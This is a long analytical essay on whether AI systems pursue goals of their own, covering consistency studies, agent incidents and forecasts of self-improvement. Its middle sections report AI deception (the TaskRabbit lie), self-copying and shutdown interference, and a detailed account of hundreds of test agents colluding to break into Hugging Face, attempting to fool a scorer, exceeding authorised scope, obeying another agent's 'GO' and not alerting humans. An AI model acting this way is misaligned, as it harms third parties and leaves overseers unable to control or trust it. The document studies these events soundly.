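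Beliefs can be inconsistent in the same two ways as answers. If the probability of snow is 30%, and a train is late 80% of the time in snow and 10% of the time otherwise, the overall probability of a late train must be 31%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven recent models follow this rule. GLM broke it mostly by giving different answers when the wording changed, so averaging its answers across wordings would help. Four other models had errors that persisted across wordings. These errors were large in the Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek models and small in the GPT model. Erratic scatter is therefore not the usual form of inconsistency in recent models, at least in judgements of probability.

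Developers also work on consistency directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. According to the paper, coherence improves with scale and with such training, but models still drift away from their usual character in long conversations and agentic sessions. If newer agents are steadier, this may be due as much to what developers chose to reward as to capability. Developers could then presumably make a model more consistent in accepting correction as well as in finishing its task.

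### Which predictions have done better

The evidence supports the capability-gain view's claim that more capable models carry out the tasks people give them more reliably. Larger models make fewer errors of both kinds, GPT-OSS-20B found the key whenever it needed it, and the leading agents of 2026 follow similar steps from one run to the next. This is roughly what Soares predicted when he argued that a system has to keep returning to its target to finish a long task. These results support the weaker half of the view, because in nearly all the tests the prompt supplied the target.

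The prediction that more capable models also develop stable goals of their own has much less support. Mazeika and colleagues' results favour it, but Ajayi and colleagues found that a larger model can have less coherent preferences than a smaller one, and neither group linked these preferences to the models' actions. The example of the useless keys shows that training can leave a model with a tendency to pursue something the user never asked for, though that tendency can be weak.

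The critics' best prediction, that models would fail erratically on long, hard tasks, held for all the leading models that Hägele and colleagues tested, and drift in long sessions still fits it. However, those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the results from August 2026 suggest that the link between difficulty and erratic behaviour may already be weaker in leading agents. Perrier and Bennett's stronger claim, that there is hardly a stable system to describe, fits the evidence less well, because a system without stable properties would not keep the same rank across Everitt and colleagues' tasks or so often choose the same tools in the same order.

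The most useful experiment for the bank would repeat Hägele and colleagues' comparison of long and short runs with current agents, and remind half of the agents of their instructions before each important step. If the reminders removed most of the inconsistency, the bank could expect erratic failures to become rarer as agents' memory improved. It would then have less reason to rely on those failures to protect it from an agent with the wrong goal.

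## What AI agents did in tests and in use

Consistency tests give a model a goal and measure how steadily the model pursues it. Other reports describe agents doing things nobody asked for, and these are harder to interpret. Knowing exactly what people did ask for helps, but popular accounts often leave this out.

### The worker on TaskRabbit

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told one such story on television and in the New York Times. In his version, OpenAI was testing whether GPT-4 could get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The model couldn't solve it, so it contacted a worker for help through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

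In 2026 the magazine Nautilus compared Harari's account with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to use TaskRabbit to hire a human who would open an account with a captcha-solving service. They had also given it a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. When the model lost track of the job halfway through, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's published account of the test left out these prompts, and Harari had repeated that account almost exactly.

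The transcripts show that GPT-4 did not come up with the plan to hire someone, but the model did make up the lie about its eyesight. Nautilus calls this a statistically likely excuse, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight. That may well be how the model arrived at it, but the lie still deceived the worker.

Nautilus found a similar gap in a story told by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it, and he concluded that it didn't want to be shut down. Nautilus read transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which researchers told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email that said its replacement would abandon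 this goal and explained how the model might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic document, so he may have had another test in mind.

He also defended his conclusion by arguing that an intelligent agent will adopt survival as an instrumental subgoal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person fetching coffee doesn't start gathering resources or making sure nobody can stop them. The Apollo test can't settle this disagreement because people fetching coffee also care about other things, whereas the prompt instructed the model to care about nothing except its goal.

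### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran a test in which models were not told to put a goal above everything else. Each model worked through some simple maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven of 100 runs.

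Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the instructions conflicted. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, but not which mattered more. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown came first, it stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that some newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered even when instructed not to, although clearer wording considerably reduced the interference.

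Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from unclear instructions, and little of it from a wish to survive. This supports Christiano's point that people can control what an agent pursues by changing the prompt. But when o3 was not told which instruction took priority, it usually treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its maths problems. That result is still a warning, because people often give unclear instructions.

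### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unclear wording explains much less of what happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

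The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. But the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

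On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read what it wrote, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer.

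Some of them looked for clues on Hugging Face. On 11 July one agent found a way to read private files there, and others quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours. Most of the activity ended early on 12 July, when many runs stopped at once for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

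The agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning text each agent generated before acting. They had an AI model classify this text for 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table gives the most informative ones.

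| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. The two accounts are compatible, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution and also show how the scorer had judged it.

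These counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis. This OpenAI model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that its output tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that this output misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing. The evidence about what the agents did is stronger, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

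The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) claim, published four weeks before that report appeared, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged this too and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the AI "wasn't trying to break things", and the employee was probably right about the lack of malice. One agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk.

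Very few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and did not take part. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away", but gives no number. None of the agents whose transcripts the investigators searched tried to alert a human, and no more than six considered it. Scruples did affect some of the agents' actions. One agent taking part in an intrusion asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent in the intrusion objected that this would be social engineering, though the intrusion itself was much more serious.

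### What training had rewarded

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a technical report, OpenAI says it had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of the training tasks were also faulty. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way of setting it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. Attempts of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

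Impossible tasks encouraged the same behaviour in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer.

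Setting the time of a post and breaking into a server have little in common, but in both cases the agent got around an obstacle that should have stopped it. This is closer to a lasting tendency than anything researchers have found in networks that play Sokoban or models that write rhyming couplets. However, the goal still changed with the task, and only the way of pursuing it carried over.

### Obedience or pursuit

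A September 2026 article in Social Europe takes the incident as evidence that AI agents have no agency at all. Its author holds that agents must originate their own goals, and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents spent days on impossible tasks and never questioned them. The author thinks real agents would have refused the work or broken out in order to be free.

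People also carry out absurd orders, but the author argues that they have to overcome their own judgement or discomfort to do so, whereas a system without ends of its own has nothing to overcome. The author thinks the agents that gave up their runs for the others made no real sacrifice, because systems of this kind routinely start and stop copies of themselves and training had taught these models to cooperate. The author attributes the few refusals to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and joined the attack in others.

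On the capability-gain view, the same events show agents that kept going when their task was impossible, divided up the work and pursued subgoals that no human had chosen. On both views, nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack and the agents were dangerous, but the two views lead to different predictions.

| Prediction | Reading that makes it | Evidence from July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents don't try to preserve themselves | Obedience | Some risked or ended their own runs to help others |
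| Refusals are chance events that don't depend on reasons | Obedience | Nobody has tested this |
| Agents collect access that their own task doesn't require | Capability gain | Many did |
| Agents work around attempts to stop them | Capability gain | They often evaded automatic checks but rarely considered evading people |

The evidence about self-preservation only slightly favours the obedience reading, because the agents that volunteered for risky experiments often had little to lose. They had often already seen the correct flag, so they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run, then agreed because its own chances were "maybe already near zero".

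The main weakness of the obedience reading is its account of the assigned goal. OpenAI told the agents to use a particular flaw and nothing else, and the agents broke that instruction to get a passing score. If we call passing the real assignment because the agents ended up pursuing it, no behaviour could ever count as disobedience.

The goal of passing the test doesn't explain everything the agents did either. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. In one case, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote that it shouldn't. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no human had given the order.

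The Social Europe article is probably right that training produced this cooperation, and OpenAI thinks so too. But that doesn't mean people assigned it. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so, and they went on to cooperate where it had tried to keep them apart, which is the kind of mismatch Soares warned about.

The argument about refusals is also hasty. If the ability to refuse is the test of agency, the agents that refused seem to have passed it. The author can dismiss their refusals as chance, but then it is hard to see what a machine could do to pass. A better test would be to take the agent that refused and restart it a hundred times from the same point, varying only the facts it gave as its reason. In some runs, for instance, Hugging Face could have given permission. If the agent refused far more often without permission than with it, its refusals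 would depend on reasons even though they varied from run to run.

The capability-gain reading isn't entirely right either. The group was powerful but often disorganised. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. They misunderstood how the test worked and spent days on a problem that didn't exist. This looks rather like the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect, except that hundreds of agents made the same mistake together, which they could do because they were mostly copies of one model reading the same messages.

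### How often it happens

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a smaller incident, for which there are better figures on how common such behaviour was. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm.

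Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%, even if the runs were independent. The split between the two models is hard to interpret because the number of actions by each model depends partly on how many runs it had, and Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it ran the challenge "across several models".

The conditions also made such actions more likely. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models internet access and disables some of their safety filters to test their capabilities. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. So the reply to the shutdown experiments applies here too, and clearer instructions might have prevented some of these actions. They may not have prevented all of them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*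 reports that AISI also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and deception is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

Figures like these can't show whether models act outside their permitted bounds more as they become more capable. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two come from different companies, so they may differ in training as much as in ability.

Counting only completed attacks would also be misleading, because the count depends on both a model's inclination to attack and its skill. In a made-up example, a newer model completes an attack in 30% of its runs and an older one in 6%. If both tried in 40% of their runs, the newer model succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the older one in 15%, so the whole difference is due to skill. To separate the two, testers have to count failed attempts as well, as AISI did, and do this for several models from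 different companies.

That distinction matters less to the people at risk, because a more skilful model is more dangerous even if it is no more inclined to attack. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym in conditions closer to ordinary use, with the instructions and software that its customers get, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. A 100-fold fall would reduce a rate of 8% to 0.08%, or eight runs in every 10,000. A company that runs a few agents a week might never see such an attack, but one that runs thousands a day could have several.

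### Who has to answer for it

Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials and secure its servers regardless of whether the agents chose their own goals or got them from OpenAI. For a victim, the origin of a goal matters mainly because it affects whether the attacker will come back. A human attacker with his own aims may try again later, while an agent that is only working on a task should stop when the run ends, as most of these did. But OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents in new runs set up another within two days. Training had left them with the tendency to build one, even though they had no memory of the old board.

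The Social Europe article warns that talk of real agency would let companies blame their machines. It argues that people are always responsible because they define the goals and the conditions. The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on denying agency. A dog has aims that its owner never chose, and the owner may still have to pay if it bites someone. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees are agents. If AI systems turned out to set some of their own goals, companies would have more reason to supervise them.

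OpenAI can be faulted for rewarding the model for some of this behaviour in training, giving it impossible tasks and testing it with fewer safeguards than its products have. It also had warnings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

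Other people made smaller mistakes. The test's designers accidentally included impossible tasks, and some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. Neither group could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would exploit these mistakes together, but OpenAI had seen its agents cooperating in training. Even so, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model behind most of it.

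## Whether capability will grow fast and turn into power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were numerous and persistent, but the company had locked out the last of them within about two days. A system that pursues goals poses limited danger as long as people can contain it. The capability-gain view therefore depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is now and on that capability bringing influence over the world, both of which critics doubt.

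### Effort divided by resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the growth of machine intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation effort / resistance to improvement

Effort is the work that people, or the system itself, put into making the system more intelligent. Resistance, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how much effort each further gain takes. Bostrom gave no units for either, so the ratio of effort to resistance isn't enough to make a forecast, but it shows what a forecast depends on.

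Suppose a system has a capability of 100, is improving by 10 points a year, and does all the work of improving itself, so effort rises in proportion to capability. The table shows its later capability under three assumptions about resistance.

| Years from now | Resistance stays the same | Resistance rises in proportion to capability | Resistance rises with the square of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
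| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 272 | 200 | 173 |
| 20 | 739 | 300 | 224 |
| 50 | 14,841 | 600 | 332 |

With constant resistance, capability grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years. If resistance rises in proportion to capability, a system that is twice as capable applies twice the effort, but each gain also takes twice as much effort, so capability grows linearly, by 10 points a year. If resistance rises faster than capability, progress slows even though the system's effort keeps increasing.

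*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses the exponential and linear cases to argue that self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Resistance to further improvement may well rise, because a system looking for improvements will probably find the easy ones first.

### What a system cannot get by rewriting itself

Benthall then asked how much resistance a system would meet if it tried to improve by changing its own program. He chose the task of prediction, since nearly every plan relies on it, and treated it as an application of Bayes's theorem. Such a system could improve in four ways:

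- It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect.
- It could calculate faster, until it reached the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way of choosing these before it sees any data.
- It could learn from better data, which it has to get from the world.

He concluded that a system can't get far by self-modification alone. It would need more hardware and data, which depend on its surroundings and may become harder to obtain. He did not claim that this was decisive.

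The way companies train models today partly supports him. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. So the people who improve these systems need a lot of hardware to find out which ideas work.

But the limits on calculation may be a long way off. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Some of the drop came from better data, and one researcher they cite thinks most of it did. Still, a system that found a way to cut computing needs by another factor of 700 would be far more powerful on the same chips.

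The limit on starting assumptions is also less strict than it sounds. Engineers build many network designs, test each one on text it wasn't trained on and keep the one that predicts best, so in effect they choose better assumptions. Benthall could fairly say that this is learning from data, but then starting assumptions aren't a separate limit.

The need for data slows a system down more in some subjects than in others. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed little more than the rules of chess and enough computing power to play better than any human, because it could generate its own games. A coding model can similarly write programs and run tests on them, but nobody can generate the results of a drug trial this way.

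There is also some evidence that better training methods need more hardware to be effective. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that methods had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by the method's quality or by the computing power itself, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, raising the quality from 1 to 10 would increase capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 would add nothing without more computing power. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have ever more computing power. If chips became scarce, they might look for different methods.

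### Longer tasks

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
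| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the others from later updates. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using a stricter 80% success rate.

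METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that are long enough for it to fail. If a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that passes three of them by luck instead of two will seem to have a much longer horizon. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and it can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

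A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can leave a model unsupervised for 16 hours. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear measures of success, and the model fails about half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate that a bank would not accept. Soares expects systems that finish long tasks to want things in his behavioural sense, but the horizon measures only whether they finish.

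Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind it, the best score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Since 2024 the best score has risen almost linearly, by roughly 14 or 15 points a year.

Progress over the same period therefore looks exponential on one scale and linear on the other. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had warned of a similar problem in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. He objected that Bostrom's equations treated intelligence as a single quantity, and that Bostrom's expectation of rapid growth depended heavily on this simplification. Since whether capability seems to be "exploding" depends partly on the measure chosen, it is more useful to ask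 whether AI is itself speeding up research.

### AI that works on AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. It adds that no system yet designs its own successor without human help, and that such a system is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues quote two of the report's findings. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared its models' research decisions with people's, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

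In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

These figures measure how much work AI does, but not how much faster models improve as a result. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be adding features that few people need. If AI had already doubled the overall pace of progress, we would expect Epoch's index to have risen by closer to 30 points a year than 15, but it hasn't. The index last clearly accelerated around April 2024, before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code.

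That isn't conclusive, because most of the rise in AI-led research happened within the past year and may not have affected finished models yet. Progress might also have slowed without AI's help, because a steady pace takes more and more effort if each discovery is harder than the last.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to calculate whether AI research can now produce self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. This is a measurable form of Bostrom's ratio.

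In their estimate, a 1% gain in the efficiency of training methods raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. It also makes the next gain harder to find, so research effort has to grow by about 1% to keep up the pace. If each point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive, which just offsets the extra difficulty. Above 15%, progress speeds up by itself, and below 15% it slows unless companies add people or chips.

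The economists then estimated the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would require about a ninefold gain.

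Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a gain of 2 would be only about 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research, so an engineer who works twice as fast doesn't double the output of a laboratory that is waiting for experiments to finish.

But the threshold is uncertain too. The economists assume that the efficiency of training methods and research effort each triple every year, but they also list higher estimates for efficiency, which give different thresholds when put into their formula.

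| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than the economists assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration look unlikely so far, but it can't rule one out. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their estimates a very loose first draft and said they could not exclude "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

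The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so the latest models may contribute more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution has been rising.

A company could improve its models very quickly without being close to the point where progress sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines that point using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is how many equally large improvements each improvement leads to in the next generation of models. Gains compound if it is above one and die out if it is below one. In the simplest version of this model, hiring better researchers speeds up progress without changing that number.

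### Spurts and narrow gains

Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each needing 50 hours of computing time. If AI makes one step 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, so training is almost twice as fast. Further work on that step can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help much more with some parts of research than others.

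It will probably help most with tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster. Models could then become much better at coding and mathematics without getting much better at running a business or negotiating a treaty. But a system good only at improving benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

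Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to developing new models, but that adding more agents and computing power will lead to more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to a straight line in retrospect. This is a plausible guess from experience, and it fits the steady rise of Epoch's index. In a METR study from August 2025, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that a broad measure of the computing power behind AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experts gave a median of 20%.

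### Capability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that too much of this debate is about the laboratory. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades while people redesigned factories and wrote safety rules. They argued that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it.

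Davis had made a similar point about Bostrom's argument. Humans gained enormous power from a fairly small increase in brain size, but much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligent machine's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. He added that a faster machine can do nothing that a slower one couldn't do with more time. That is true of proving theorems, but in a contest such as a cyberattack, a side that takes ten times as long usually loses.

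In a later guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A new model has to become a product, customers have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. At each stage, people can decide how much to trust it. A bank, for example, can let an agent draft payments for a year before letting it send any. In the original essay, they argued that a system that misunderstood instructions would fail such early trials, so nobody would give it control of anything important.

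Narayanan and Kapoor also gave examples of how cautiously people adopt machine learning. They reviewed about 50 uses of it to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals that adopted a newer tool for detecting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing had to be safe enough for public roads.

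This is a strong argument about products, but the July attack is a problem for it. OpenAI was testing those agents, most of which ran on a research model it never meant to release, and nobody decided to give them access to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that giving a model tools and letting it run is already a form of deployment. That seems reasonable, but it would mean that much of the riskiest deployment happens inside a few companies, where customers and regulators have little say.

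### The boldest users

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI soon automating its own development. The project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast a technology spreads. It gives the example of individual doctors who started asking ChatGPT while hospitals deliberated over sepsis software. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also notes that millions of people went on using the chatbot on one of the world's most influential websites after an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler".

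In their scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules and can use a new model the day it is ready, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an acceleration in AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. The surveys of doctors asked different questions, and both are now old. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the economy as a whole, but their figures on doctors and ordinary users don't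 bear on the point about AI companies.

### Speed limits and the human level

The AI Futures Project also questions whether the world limits how fast AI can learn. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so no law of nature required self-driving cars to take 20 years. The cars took that long because present systems need far more data than people do, and future systems may need less. One reader of the reply objected that learners don't start from nothing. When people learn to ride a motorcycle, their bodies make steering movements that no one has taught them, which suggests that evolution supplied much of the skill. This weakens the comparison with teenagers, though large models also have a great deal of knowledge before anyone teaches them a particular job.

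Learning from less data would not remove every limit on the speed of progress. If a drug's side effects take two years to appear, even a very clever researcher has to wait two years to see them. A better researcher would make faster progress by running fewer useless trials, but would still have to wait for the results of the useful ones.

Some people say the word "superintelligence" is meaningless because intelligence can't be measured on one scale. The AI Futures Project compares them to someone who denies that any machine could be larger than a human because size might mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. This is a good answer to the claim that the word is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligent machine.

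Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why that limit should be at the level of today's best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they did not mean a biological limit, because people also get better when they have better tools, including AI. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. This suggests that AI can be much more persuasive than trained humans, but it may not refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's own interests.

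The two sides also disagree about what would contain a more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on monitoring, audits and restricted permissions. The AI Futures Project accepts these measures for systems near the human level, but says that relying on them for later systems would be like using a good password to keep out a national intelligence service. It advises giving AI the right goals to avoid creating such an enemy. The comparison assumes that AI will pursue goals and be highly capable, which are the points in dispute, so it will persuade only people who already expect both.

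### Revisions in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. But a footnote to their guide admits that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture Narayanan (2026) gave in Seoul in July, gives this condition more prominence. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave self-improvement as an example of such a break. He said people should take the possibility seriously, though it didn't worry him much. In a post about the lecture, reprinted by Machine Learning Times (2026), he also denied that any milestone in a company's laboratory would settle the question.

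The AI Futures Project changed its emphasis in the same month. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The group still expects superintelligence, but its plan assumes that people can control the pace, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about human choices. Cunningham and colleagues mention a less deliberate constraint, local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

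### What would change their minds

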